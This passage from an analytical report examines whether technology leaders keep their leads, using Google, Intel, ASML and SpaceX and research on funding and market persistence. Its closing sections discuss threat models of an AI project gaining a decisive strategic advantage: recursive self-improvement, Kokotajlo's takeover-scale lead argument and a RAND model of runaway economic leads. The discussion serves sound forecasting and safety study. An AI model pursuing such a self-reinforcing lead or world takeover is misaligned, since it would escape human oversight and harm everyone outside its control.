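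However, Puffert says they never answered David's argument that QWERTY became the standard largely because typing schools happened to teach touch typing on it first. David's explanation could be true even if the keyboards were equally good. Chance might decide which product wins a market without making the result much worse for users.

Defenders of path dependence, the idea that where an economy ends up depends on how it got there, also reply that people often can't foresee enough to avoid a bad outcome. Kenneth Arrow, who wrote the foreword to Arthur's collected papers, said that Arthur's approach applies when people have limited information. In the example above, the owner of B would pay the first 20 buyers only if it knew that B would improve three times as fast as A. With a new technology, most people may have chosen before anyone knows that. Puffert adds that inefficiency was never the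 main point for Arthur and David, and that it also matters which firm gets the profits.

This report is about whether leaders stay ahead, so a lasting lead counts even if users would be better off with something else. The dispute still offers evidence about when a lead can survive. Sony's Betamax video recorders had a two-year head start on VHS, but VHS overtook them because it could record for longer, according to Liebowitz and Margolis. Railway gauge is a stronger example of a lasting lead. More than half of the world's routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width that George Stephenson copied from coal tramways near Newcastle. Most engineers have favoured a wider track, Puffert writes, but a railway that changed its gauge alone could no longer run its trains on its neighbours' lines.

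A person can change search engine without anyone else having to change too. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, there is also little evidence so far that Google's position is harmful lock-in. In the search experiment's model, letting people try Bing before they choose would barely make them better off, although Google would lose some market share. The model leaves out what advertisers might gain from closer competition and how much both engines might improve if they had to compete harder for users.

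## Does early success bring the money that preserves it?

The clicks from Google's extra users seem to do little to widen its lead, but those users also bring in money. Google took in $962 million in 2003, nearly all of it from advertising, and spent more than five times as much on research as in 2001.

Early success can attract more resources. Investors and donors back the team that seems to be ahead, skilled people want to join it, and its profits pay for research and distribution. Google, for example, used some of its profits to pay for being the default search engine. A team can gain these advantages even if it didn't deserve its early success. Outsiders can see that it succeeded, but they usually have to guess how much of that was luck.

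### Where Google's money came from

In June 1999 Google raised $25 million from Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins, venture capital firms that buy stakes in young companies. The Wall Street Journal considered this a lot even for an internet company, according to Internet News' *Google Gets Backing From Heavy Hitters*. Google needed the money because it lost $20.8 million over 1999 and 2000 before making its first profit in 2001.

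AltaVista had far more money. CMGI agreed that month to pay $2.3 billion for most of the company. That money went to AltaVista's previous owner, not into its research budget, but AltaVista could still afford more than 600 staff. Google had only 284 at the end of 2001, by which time it had overtaken AltaVista. Investors kept Google going, but they don't seem to have given it more to spend than its main rival had.

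The table shows what happened next, in millions of dollars. The figures come from Google's *Form S-1* (2004), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. Net revenue excludes advertising money Google passed on to partner websites, and research spending excludes stock-based pay.

| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | 0.2 | 19.1 | 86.4 | 347.8 | 961.9 |
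| Research and development | 2.9 | 10.5 | 16.5 | 31.7 | 91.2 |
| Net profit | −6.1 | −14.7 | 7.0 | 99.7 | 105.6 |
| Cash and short-term investments at year end | 20.0 | 19.1 | 33.6 | 146.3 | 334.7 |

Google's original business was licensing its search engine to other websites. It began selling ads in early 2000 and launched AdWords later that year. In AdWords, advertisers bid to place short text ads beside the results for particular searches, and from 2002 they paid only when someone clicked. Advertising made up 77 percent of net revenue in 2001 and 95 percent in 2003.

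Google had barely begun to earn advertising income when it overtook AltaVista. Advertising profits therefore can't explain how Google got ahead, though they may help explain how it stayed ahead. Most of the growth in its advertising income in 2003 came from more ads and more clicks, not from higher prices, so winning more searches led fairly directly to more money.

Google's research spending then grew in step with its revenue. It was about 12.5 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2004, according to figures in the S-1 and in Google's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for the following quarter. Four years later it was 13 percent, according to Google's *10-Q for the quarterly period ended March 31, 2008*. Revenue had grown eightfold, so research spending had risen from $81 million a quarter to $673 million. The research figures include stock pay, and the revenue figures include money passed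 on to partners. Research spending covers everything Google was developing, including products such as Gmail, so its growth overstates the growth in spending on search.

Profits also let a company try more things that will probably fail. Google encouraged its employees to spend a fifth of their time on whatever they thought would help the company most. One of the resulting products, AdSense for content, puts Google's ads on other people's websites. It launched in early 2003 and helped increase partner-site income from $12 million in 2002 to $144 million in 2003.

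Google's shares began trading in August 2004. Google had told prospective shareholders that it already generated enough cash to meet its needs, and that the law would soon have required it to report like a public company anyway. Its total assets more than doubled in three months, from $1.3 billion at the end of June to $2.9 billion at the end of September, which gave it a large reserve just as Yahoo and Microsoft were moving to their own search engines. But Google was already slightly ahead of Yahoo in US searches that year, so its lead didn't come from the money raised in the share sale.

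Yahoo wasn't short of money either. In 2003 it earned $238 million on revenue of $1.6 billion, more than twice Google's profit, according to Internet News' *Google's Numbers Live Up To Expectations*. These figures cover all of Yahoo's businesses, so they don't show how much it spent on search. Yahoo could also make money from searches in much the same way as Google, because it owned Overture, which sold advertising through bidding and was suing Google, alleging that AdWords infringed its patent.

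### Did skilled people follow?

Google's full-time staff grew from 284 at the end of 2001 to 1,628 two years later. It could attract people partly by giving them stock, which is worth most to those who expect the company to do well. In 2003 the accounting cost of stock pay for research staff was $138 million, more than everything else Google spent on research and development. When investors expect a company to win, its stock is worth more, so a struggling rival would have to offer more of its own stock, or more cash, to hire the same people.

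The accounts don't show whether people joined because Google was ahead, or whether they were better than the people its rivals hired. Google may have hired rapidly simply because it had more money for salaries. Employees may also leave once their stock has made them rich. Google warned investors in 2004 that many of its senior managers and other key employees already had full rights to their first stock options, so they might have too little financial reason to stay.

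### Separating success from merit

Researchers can't use Google's history to separate the effects of early success from the effects of having a better product, because Google's better search results attracted both users and money. They can separate the two more convincingly where nearly identical candidates have different outcomes.

In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), the sociologists Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt found such a case in the Netherlands. The main Dutch research funder ranks young scientists who apply for an early-career grant of €250,000 and funds everyone above a cutoff. The sociologists compared applicants one or two places above the cutoff with those one or two places below. The two groups had almost the same scores, so who got the grant was close to random.

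Of the applicants just above the funding cutoff, 26 percent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of those just below. Over eight years, not counting the original grant, the narrow winners received more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. The winners were also more likely to become full professors (28 percent, compared with 19 percent).

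A difference in ability is unlikely to explain this. Applicants in neighbouring positions elsewhere in the ranking did not differ significantly in their later success, so the jump at the cutoff seems to come from winning the grant. Bol and his colleagues also found no jump in publications or citations. The first grant therefore doesn't seem to have led to later ones by paying for measurably better research, though it may have given the winners time to write better proposals.

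Part of the effect arose because fewer losers applied for a mid-career grant, 40 percent compared with 59 percent of the winners. If the winners who applied had succeeded only as often as the losers who applied, about 15 percent of all winners would have won a second grant. The difference in application rates would then explain about 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups, and the winners' higher success rate when they applied would explain the rest.

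A larger study suggests that the effect is usually much smaller. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a 2025 preprint by Traag, Brady and colleagues, repeated the comparison for six funders in Canada, Luxembourg, Austria and the UK. Overall, 26 percent of applicants who had won early funding received later funding, compared with 15 percent of those who had not. Among applicants close to the cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 percent, so most of the overall difference seems to reflect differences between the applicants. The researchers' estimate also leaves about a 9 percent chance that early funding didn't help at all.

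Traag and his colleagues then modelled all 109,624 applications, using citations and review scores to estimate each applicant's quality. For an applicant of average quality, early funding raised the chance of applying again within five years from 29 to 36 percent. Early funding did not reliably improve the scores reviewers gave later applications. In these countries, early winners seem to have gained mainly because they kept applying, not because reviewers favoured them. The study couldn't follow people who took their ideas to another funder, so it may overstate how many gave up.

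The Dutch and international results differ on how reviewers treat earlier winners, but in both, people who missed out were less likely to compete again. Similarly, a leading company can keep its position without improving if its rivals leave, as Yahoo did when it gave up its own search engine.

### Does early success help investors too?

Venture capital is closer to Google's case than science is, because firms compete under different conditions from scientists. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018) asked why venture firms that do well at first tend to keep doing well. Their data included 46,013 investments made between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE (2019), the business school where Sampsa Samila works. They counted an investment as a clear success if the start-up later went public, which happened for about a fifth of the investments.

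Each additional success among a firm's first ten investments raised the success rate of its later ones by about 1.6 percentage points, or 8 percent of the average rate. About half of this increase disappeared in comparisons of investments made in the same year, state and industry and at the same stage of a start-up's growth. The rest might have come from skill at choosing start-ups or helping them grow.

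To test this, they replaced each firm's own early record with a predicted one, based on the results of other investors who had backed similar start-ups at the same time. This removes the effect of the firm's skill with particular companies. A firm that started in a thriving field would have a good predicted record even if it chose badly within that field. The predicted records were about as strongly associated with later success as the real ones. Backing the right kind of start-up at the right time therefore seems to have been enough to produce the advantage.

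Skill at choosing promising fields doesn't explain it either, because firms that had started well were no better at this than other firms when they moved into new kinds of investment.

Nanda and his colleagues think early success gives venture capital firms access to better deals. A promising start-up can often choose its investors, and founders may accept a lower price from a prestigious firm because they expect its name or contacts to help. Successful firms more often invested alongside others and waited until a start-up had passed its riskiest stage. Accounting for such changes removed 57 to 74 percent of the persistence in success that remained when comparing investments in the same year, state, industry and stage.

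The economists couldn't see which deals each firm had been offered, so they inferred this explanation from how firms behaved. Their method also assumes that starting in a thriving field helps a firm later only by giving it early success, though the firm might also have gained useful contacts or knowledge there. They tested moderate departures from this assumption and got similar results. The study measures how often investments succeeded, not how much they earned, so some firms may still be better at putting more money into their biggest winners.

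The advantage lasted a decade or more but had almost disappeared by a firm's 60th investment. It faded partly because less successful firms dropped out, but mostly because the remaining firms became more alike. Reputation can keep bringing a firm opportunities long after its original luck, without making it permanently better than its competitors.

Mutual funds, which buy shares on public markets, show almost no such persistence. Nanda and his colleagues suggest this is because anyone can buy a share at the market price, whereas a founder can turn an investor away. By the same reasoning, a technology leader should gain most from its reputation where it competes for something scarce, such as a particular engineer or a partnership with a large website. Google's reputation could help it get both, but a well-funded rival could still buy computers.

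### When money doesn't preserve a lead

Research spending may bring diminishing returns. A reviewer of the replication by Traag and colleagues cites a study of academic funding that found this. Suppose a leader spends nine times as much on research as its rival, but the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of spending. The leader then makes discoveries only three times as fast, so its rival has fewer to copy to keep pace than it would if discoveries rose in proportion to spending.

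A leader's profits also offer less protection against a rival with another source of income. Suppose each search brings in one cent of advertising revenue, and the leader handles 800 billion searches a year while the rival handles 100 billion. The leader takes in $8 billion and the rival $1 billion. If both spend $2 billion on their engines, the leader has $6 billion left and the rival loses $1 billion. A start-up would eventually run out of money, but a company with a profitable business elsewhere could cover that loss for decades.

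Microsoft could pay for search with profits from Windows and Office. In 2004 it had more than 20 times as many employees as Google and much more cash, and Google told investors it expected Microsoft to use both to compete with it. Microsoft then spent heavily on search for years and narrowed the gap in quality, but Bing's market share stayed small.

Microsoft came close to Google in search quality despite Google's profits, but its own wealth didn't win it the market. Experiments with Bing showed that improving a search engine does little to win users who never try it. Microsoft may well have spent less on search than Google did, so its experience doesn't prove that outspending Google would have failed.

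Money can also help a follower skip some of the work. Yahoo had bought the search engines Inktomi, AltaVista and AllTheWeb, so it didn't have to build a replacement for Google's results from scratch. It still fell behind Google in the years that followed.

Finally, a leader's success can persuade investors to fund its challengers. Before Google earned money from search advertising, investors had to bet both that the market existed and that a new company could win part of it. Once Google had published its accounts, they had to bet only on the new company. Investors may put more money into replacing a very profitable leader than into entering an unproven market, even if the challenger is less likely to succeed. They have since put large sums into AI assistants that compete with Google to answer people's questions.

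Investors who backed an early leader can later back its rival. Michael Moritz of Sequoia Capital, who had invested early in Yahoo, joined Google's board as part of the 1999 deal. He was still a director of Yahoo at the time, according to the announcement reproduced by Gilbane (1999).

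## How often have other technology leaders stayed ahead?

Market leaders often stay in front for decades. In 27 of 45 Japanese manufacturing industries, the firm with the largest market share in the mid-1970s kept first place for the next 23 years. But about 20 of the leaders would have lasted that long if market shares had drifted at random, so this is not strong evidence that leads last.

These figures come from Sutton (2007), in *Dinámica de participación en el mercado*, the Spanish version of the Japanese study mentioned earlier. He wanted to settle an old dispute between economists who follow the business historian Alfred Chandler and those who follow Joseph Schumpeter. Chandler's followers expect leaders to last because they have abilities that rivals are slow to acquire, while Schumpeter's expect rivals to leapfrog them. If a typical leader lasts 20 years, both groups can claim that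 as support, because neither has worked out how long a lead would last by chance.

### What chance would predict

To find out, Sutton needed to know how much market shares usually change in a year. Large firms gained and lost more percentage points than small ones, but less in proportion to their size. The typical change grew roughly with the square root of a firm's share:

typical change in share = k × √share

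Here k is a constant that differs between industries. If a firm with 10 percent of the market typically gains or loses 1 percentage point a year, a firm with 40 percent typically gains or loses 2. Those changes equal a tenth of the smaller firm's share and a twentieth of the larger firm's.

A likely reason is that large firms sell more products. If each product has good and bad years independently of the others, some of these cancel out, so the total share of a firm with four times as many products typically moves only twice as far.

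Yearly changes in the square root of a firm's market share are about the same size for large and small firms, so Sutton could pool the changes from every firm in an industry. In a computer simulation, he started with the firms' actual shares, drew changes from the pool at random and recorded whether any rival overtook the leader within 23 years.

The simulation predicted that the leader would lose first place in about 25 of the 45 industries, with a 95 percent confidence interval whose lower bound was 19.2. The actual number was 18, so leaders lasted somewhat longer than expected by chance.

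The benchmark treats the leading firms' gains and losses as independent, which is wrong for the seven most concentrated industries. Without those industries, the bottom of the interval is 18.1, barely above the real figure. On the other hand, large firms lost a little market share on average. Allowing for this raises the predicted number of changes to 28, which makes the leaders' persistence more striking.

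The extra persistence was also limited to 35 of the 45 industries, where leaders lasted longer than the benchmark predicted. In the other ten, a rival overtook the leader within the first five years, and leadership then changed hands about as often as predicted. Sutton found no standard feature of an industry that explained the difference.

An earlier version of Sutton's study, from 2004, includes examples that help explain why. Japanese margarine makers kept introducing new varieties, but their market shares hardly moved because they copied one another's successes at once. In cash registers, the technology changed from electromagnetic machines to electronic ones and then to computer networks, and the lead passed between firms as each gained a technical advantage. Japanese brewers competed by introducing new bottles and cans in the late 1970s, with little effect on their shares. When Asahi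 introduced a dry beer in the 1980s, its rivals were slow to respond, and it rose from fourth place to second. Sutton suggests that they didn't expect the beer to succeed. Outside researchers can rarely measure such expectations in advance.

The study covers market leads, mostly in established industries, and no new entrant took first place in any of them. Google overtook AltaVista within three years of incorporating, so web search was a much less settled market.

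### The first firms in new markets

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) studied how leaders fared from the start of a market. They used old articles and books to find the first firm to sell in each of 36 product categories, including chewing gum, video recorders and personal computers. They also identified each category's early leader, the firm with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly. The table shows how both groups had done by 1990.

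| | First firm to sell | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

Only four of the 36 pioneers still led. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years. The mean was 12 years because a few led for much longer.

Earlier research had made pioneers look far more successful, partly by counting surviving followers as pioneers. Lieberman and Montgomery had complained about this in 1988, according to UCLA Anderson Review. One widely used database relied on firms to classify themselves, and 52 percent said they were among the pioneers of their market. Other researchers had named Miller Lite as the first light beer, for example, but Golder and Tellis found that Trommer's Red Letter was on sale 14 years earlier.

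In earlier research, self-described pioneers had about 30 percent of their markets on average. Golder and Tellis found an average of 19 percent for pioneers that survived, and 10 percent when they counted the failures as having no share. Leaving out the failures therefore accounts for about half of the difference between 30 and 10 percent. Golder and Tellis think the rest probably comes from how they identified the pioneers.

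They counted a pioneer as a failure if its original brand was no longer on sale in that category. One critic told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that this made the failure rate too high, since many start-ups close by selling themselves at a profit. That objection is fair if the question is whether pioneering is profitable, but it matters less here because a firm that sells itself has still lost its lead.

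The early leaders are closer to the leaders this report is about. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and usually succeeded by spending heavily to build a large market. But their record probably overstates how often such leaders stay ahead. Golder and Tellis took 12 of the 36 categories from a magazine's list of brands that had stayed at or near the top since 1923, and another seven because their supposed pioneers were famous. In the remaining 17, the early leader still led in 47 percent. Some of those markets were also less than ten years old in 1990, so their leaders had had little time to fall behind.

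Fast technological change seems to make a pioneer's position less secure. Pioneers of durable goods, such as dishwashers and fax machines, failed 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for pioneers of goods such as soap and soft drinks. Golder and Tellis think this is because technology changes faster in durable goods. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found that pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often in markets with strong "vintage effects", where later entrants benefit from newer technology. Pioneers also did worse where buyers cared more about quality than variety.

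### A head start by luck

Pioneers choose to go first, so those that succeed may have been better firms to begin with. Zeng (2025), in *The making of high-tech spillovers*, identified a group of American firms that seem to have got ahead largely by luck.

In the mid-1950s, corporate laboratories made semiconductor devices from either silicon or germanium. Eight engineers founded Fairchild Semiconductor in 1957, and within months one of them, Jean Hoerni, thought of protecting a device's delicate parts with a layer of silicon oxide. This method became the basis for making microchips. Germanium's oxide was unsuitable, so laboratories that had already worked with silicon gained a head start.

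In an earlier draft marked as preliminary, *The making of high-tech clusters*, Zeng (2024) compares laboratories in the same research field that held silicon patents with those that held only germanium ones. Zeng measures how the difference between the two groups changed after Fairchild's breakthrough, so constant differences cancel out. The groups had similar characteristics before the breakthrough. The draft estimates that choosing germanium reduced a laboratory's microchip patents in that field by about 41 percent by 1965, which Zeng conservatively equates to a three-year delay.

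The 2025 version reports that the lucky firms quickly became leaders. Other inventors kept citing their patents, and the firms kept announcing new products in the fields where they were ahead. Unlike in the race of random discoveries described earlier, past luck apparently improved a team's chance of making the next discovery, perhaps because silicon laboratories could start building on the new technique while the others were still changing materials.

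The leaders shared some of their knowledge by presenting applied research to industry associations and publishing more technical bulletins about manufacturing. Zeng argues that this helped rivals but also advertised the leaders' products by making them seem more distinctive. The 2024 draft found that leaders mostly shared manufacturing techniques that could attract customers and held back experimental details that would have been more useful to competitors.

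Laboratories may not have chosen silicon entirely by luck. Silicon devices tolerated heat better than germanium ones, which mattered to military buyers, so the two groups of laboratories may have had different customers. The study also measures patents and products, not how long rivals needed to catch up. An individual leader could still lose its position. Fairchild lost many of its best engineers, including Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, who left in 1968 to found Intel.

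### Intel, ASML and SpaceX

One way to compare leads in different technologies is by how long the nearest rival took to repeat the leader's advance. The table shows this for three well-known leaders as of the end of 2025.

| Leader | Advance | First achieved | Repeated by nearest rival | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Selling chips with FinFET transistors | April 2012 | Early 2015 (Samsung) | About 3 years |
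| ASML | Supplying extreme ultraviolet machines for volume chipmaking | 2018 | Not yet | At least 7 years |
| SpaceX | Landing an orbital rocket's booster | December 2015 | November 2025 (Blue Origin) | Almost 10 years |
| SpaceX | Flying a landed booster again | March 2017 | Not yet | Almost 9 years |

A FinFET is a transistor with a raised fin of silicon, which lets the chip control the current better and waste less of it. Intel began selling chips with these transistors in 2012. Samsung followed in early 2015 and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC later that year. Intel had also held a long lead earlier. In 2007 it introduced a new insulating material and metal gates for its transistors, and rivals did not sell chips with both until 2011.

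Intel then lost its lead within one generation. It planned to more than double the number of transistors in a given area with its next process, called 10-nanometre, which it expected to have ready by about 2016. Technical problems delayed large-scale production until 2019. TSMC had started volume production of a process with a similar density in 2018, under the name 7-nanometre. (These names are marketing labels, so the numbers can't be compared directly.)

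Increasing returns had helped Intel for decades. It sold huge numbers of processors for personal computers, which paid for new factories and gave its engineers more practice at finding and fixing defects. But smartphones created an even larger demand for advanced chips, and Intel's rival TSMC began to gain the same advantages by making them for Apple and many other companies. Intel's trouble may also have been partly bad luck, though it had taken a large risk by trying to improve so much in one step.

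Research spending and government investment have not been enough to restore Intel's market lead, though it may have regained part of its lead in quality. Intel remained one of the industry's largest spenders on research, and in August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent. By the end of that year, Intel and TSMC had both begun volume production of their next generation of chips. Intel was first to supply power from the back of the chip, which TSMC had scheduled for the second half of 2026. But TSMC had about 70 percent of the revenue from making chips for other companies, and Intel was still looking for large outside customers.

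ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print patterns on chips. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines fire a laser at tiny droplets of tin, which give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in the previous generation. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, but air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines have to guide it with extremely smooth mirrors in a vacuum.

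ASML sent its first full-size prototypes of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to research centres in 2006, but manufacturers didn't use the machines to make chips in large numbers until 2018. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, never sold a commercial EUV machine. In 2012 ASML's three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to buy 23 percent of the company for about €3.9 billion and to contribute another €1.4 billion to its research. The customers had little reason to pay for the same research twice, so ASML's lead brought in money that a second developer would have struggled to raise.

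This resembles a race that is worth running for one firm but not for two. A government can change that calculation. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, which gives China a reason to build its own even if doing so would never be profitable. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. According to Reuters, the government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

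SpaceX landed the booster, or first stage, of an orbital rocket in December 2015 and flew a used booster in March 2017. Blue Origin had landed a rocket a month before SpaceX did, but it was a smaller one that couldn't put anything into orbit. In November 2025, Blue Origin landed the booster of its orbital rocket, New Glenn, on its second attempt, and planned to fly the same booster again in 2026. Two Chinese rockets reached orbit in December 2025, but their boosters failed to land.

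Early success brought SpaceX money at a critical time. Its first three rockets failed, and it was nearly out of cash when the fourth reached orbit in September 2008. Three months later NASA awarded it a $1.6 billion contract. A fourth failure might have ended the company, so luck probably mattered too.

SpaceX benefited from increasing returns later, when reusing boosters made it cheaper to launch often and frequent launches gave engineers more chances to improve the rocket. The company also created much of its own demand by launching thousands of satellites for Starlink, its internet service. It launched its Falcon 9 rocket about 165 times in 2025, and by then one booster had flown more than 30 times.

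Still, the ten years overstate how hard the landing was to copy, because several competitors hardly tried. Europe's Ariane 6 and the American rocket Vulcan both made their first flights in 2024, more than eight years after SpaceX's landing, and neither could land its booster. Their developers had doubted that reuse would save money unless a rocket flew very often. Like the brewers who were slow to respond to Asahi, they may have lost more time because they misjudged the advance than because they couldn't copy it.

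The three leads lasted for different reasons. Intel's rivals tried hard to catch up and took about three years. ASML's established competitors gave up, and several of SpaceX's competitors waited. Intel's three years is therefore a better guide than SpaceX's ten to how long a determined, well-funded rival needs to catch up.

### How common are leads of three years?

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo asked for examples of companies or research projects at least three years ahead of their nearest competitors, excluding those in niches where nobody else wanted to compete. He also hoped someone would know of solid statistics.

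Nobody who answered gave him any. One suggested Google, and thought even a competitor with unlimited money would need more than three years to match its search results and the computing infrastructure behind them. Another suggested Xerox's research centre PARC, where researchers had their own personal computers in the 1970s and developed much of what later became standard in offices, including Ethernet networks. PARC lost its advantage in equipment when mass production gave everyone else access to good computers. A third described a lead of more than ten years in a mathematical method for analysing spatial data, which only a few people understood and hardly anyone had written about.

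Others doubted that such leads were easy to recognize. NASA could be called 50 years ahead in landing people on the Moon, but for most of that time nobody was trying to catch up. Competitors may also wait to see whether a technology is worthwhile before investing in it. And some commercial databases work far better than free ones because they are carefully designed, not because their makers discovered something others lack.

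Leaders' own estimates are not very reliable either. According to IBM, its researcher Bernard Meyerson found an unexpectedly simple way to combine silicon and germanium in a chip, which he said gave the company a ten-year head start. He was well placed to know what IBM had achieved, but not what other companies were doing in secret.

A statistic would need a clear rule for what counts as the same advance. Intel's lead lasted about three years if the advance is the FinFET, but much longer if it is making the most advanced processors. Researchers would also have to include leads that haven't ended. The two completed leads in the table above average about six and a half years, but that leaves out ASML, whose lead may outlast both.

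To avoid choosing advances by their outcomes, researchers could list every major advance that trade magazines reported in a given year, then find out when a second firm sold something equivalent. This would take a lot of work. Golder and Tellis drew on 450 articles and 125 books for the easier task of finding out who sold first and who led later in 50 kinds of product.

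## Could a lead in AI research feed on itself?

The leaders described so far used their advances to win customers, money and staff, which helped people make the next discovery. An AI developer may be able to use its advance in research directly. If its AI can do AI research, each version can help build the next one, and the developer with the best AI also has the best system for doing that research.

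### The argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the theory of AI, debated this question on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

That November, Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself and uses them to make better tools, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked why anyone who would not believe UberTool's business plan should worry about an AI doing the same thing.

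Hanson set out Yudkowsky's view more fully in *Debating Yudkowsky*, after the two debated again in 2011. In this view, a research team discovers a powerful insight into how to design a thinking machine and builds an AI that uses it. That AI then finds further insights faster than all the other teams combined, even if they share their results. It redesigns itself around each insight and becomes so good at learning that within weeks it knows more than the rest of the world put together. The general advantages of software over brains don't explain this lead, because every rival's AI has them too.

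The argument holds only if a few undiscovered insights are each worth a great deal. Yudkowsky thought the gap between humans and chimps suggested that such insights exist. Hanson replied that humans pulled ahead because language let them build up knowledge over generations, and chimps couldn't copy them. Latecomers to farming and industry could copy earlier adopters and still gained a lot.

Hanson's main objection was that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements by many different users and builders. He thought AI was no exception. Most of its successes had come when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods on a larger scale.

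Hanson's closest real example of UberTool was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a competitor can use its output to make its next improvement.

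Hanson's posts about UberTool and Engelbart and his 2011 summary don't use Google as an example, though it would have been an obvious one for either side. The closest reference is to Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, on large amounts of data beating elegant theories, which is a point about AI methods rather than Google's lead. But Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far one competitor gets ahead, and several also matter in web search, including network effects, information leaks and how much past wins help future ones.

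A reader of Hanson's summary replied that even if every insight is small, an AI that produces ten or a hundred times as many per week as the best human researcher could give its owner a large advantage. Hanson's objection is stronger if the improvements also have to come from many different people, or if rivals soon learn of them.

The Transformer partly fits each side's view. It was a single design with an enormous effect, the kind of insight Yudkowsky expected. But Google's researchers published it, and other companies needed huge amounts of text and computing power to get the most out of it.

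### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a lead might be decisive even if progress is gradual and many teams contribute to it. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world, whether or not it tries. Kokotajlo accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

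Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead is enough to beat the rest of the world, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, then a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

He also expected that a leading project could keep its lead, because leaks and spying wouldn't speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Overall, he put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

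He later acknowledged that he had confused the lead in ideas with the lead in clock time. If two equally fast teams both work in secret, the time between them stays the same. A constant time lead would be enough for his argument, because a year's lead is worth more when progress is faster. But the time lead shrinks when both teams also learn from published research.

If a rival is catching up mainly through published research and that research speeds up tenfold, a three-year lead shrinks to less than four months. The leader would need to have started about thirty years ahead to stay three years ahead.

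Most cases lie between complete secrecy and complete openness. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines a leader that makes 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research. He compares public research to a strong wind that pushes two cars equally.

His model gives a simple formula if both teams find the same share, s, of their new ideas themselves, and the leader starts only slightly ahead. By the time both the stock of ideas and the pace of discovery have grown tenfold:

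fraction of the clock-time lead that remains = 10^(s − 1)

| Share of new ideas each team finds itself | Growth in the ideas lead | Clock-time lead that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 13% |
| 30% | 2 times | 20% |
| 50% | 3.2 times | 32% |
| 90% | 7.9 times | 79% |
| 100% | 10 times | 100% |

The leader's advantage in ideas grows in every row, but it keeps most of its clock-time lead only if the teams share very little.

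Kokotajlo still defends two parts of his argument. He thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in such a world and that leads of this length are fairly common in technology today. He says he has not investigated either claim in detail.

He also thinks that if one corporation made 30 percent of the important progress at the start of a several-year period of rapid change, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. The 30 percent row in the table is less favourable to the leader, but it assumes a rival that is equally good at making discoveries, whereas a corporation that large might face only much smaller rivals.

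### RAND's model of a runaway lead

Money and customers could also widen a lead in AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, models two economies, a leader and a follower, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work a person can. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower can't realistically catch up.

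Sytsma follows four gaps between the two economies:

- technology, or how good their AI is
- deployment, or how widely they use it
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and energy that run it
- capital, meaning other productive assets such as factories

Together, these determine the gap in income. He measures the gaps in logarithms, so a gap of 1 means the leader has about 2.7 times as much as the follower.

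When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, two equations govern the result:

yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

Here β is how much the leader learns from using its AI more widely, and ρ is how much better AI encourages wider use. If imitation tends to close the technology gap, λx is negative. λz is always negative in the simulations, because the follower gradually adopts AI too. When both are negative, the lead grows without limit if:

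β × ρ > λx × λz

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2 and both gaps are 1. Imitation then reduces each gap by 0.2 a year. If β and ρ are 0.1, feedback adds 0.1 a year to each gap, so the gaps close. If β and ρ are 0.3, feedback adds 0.3 and the gaps widen. The leader can therefore pull away even while its rival constantly copies it.

If λx is positive, a technology gap widens by itself because better AI is better at improving AI. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, and it is the version closest to Yudkowsky's argument.

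A shortage of hardware can restrain the leader, since an economy can't use more AI than its computers can run. But a richer economy can also build more computers. With μ for the strength of this reinvestment and λh for the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself, the lead now grows if:

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

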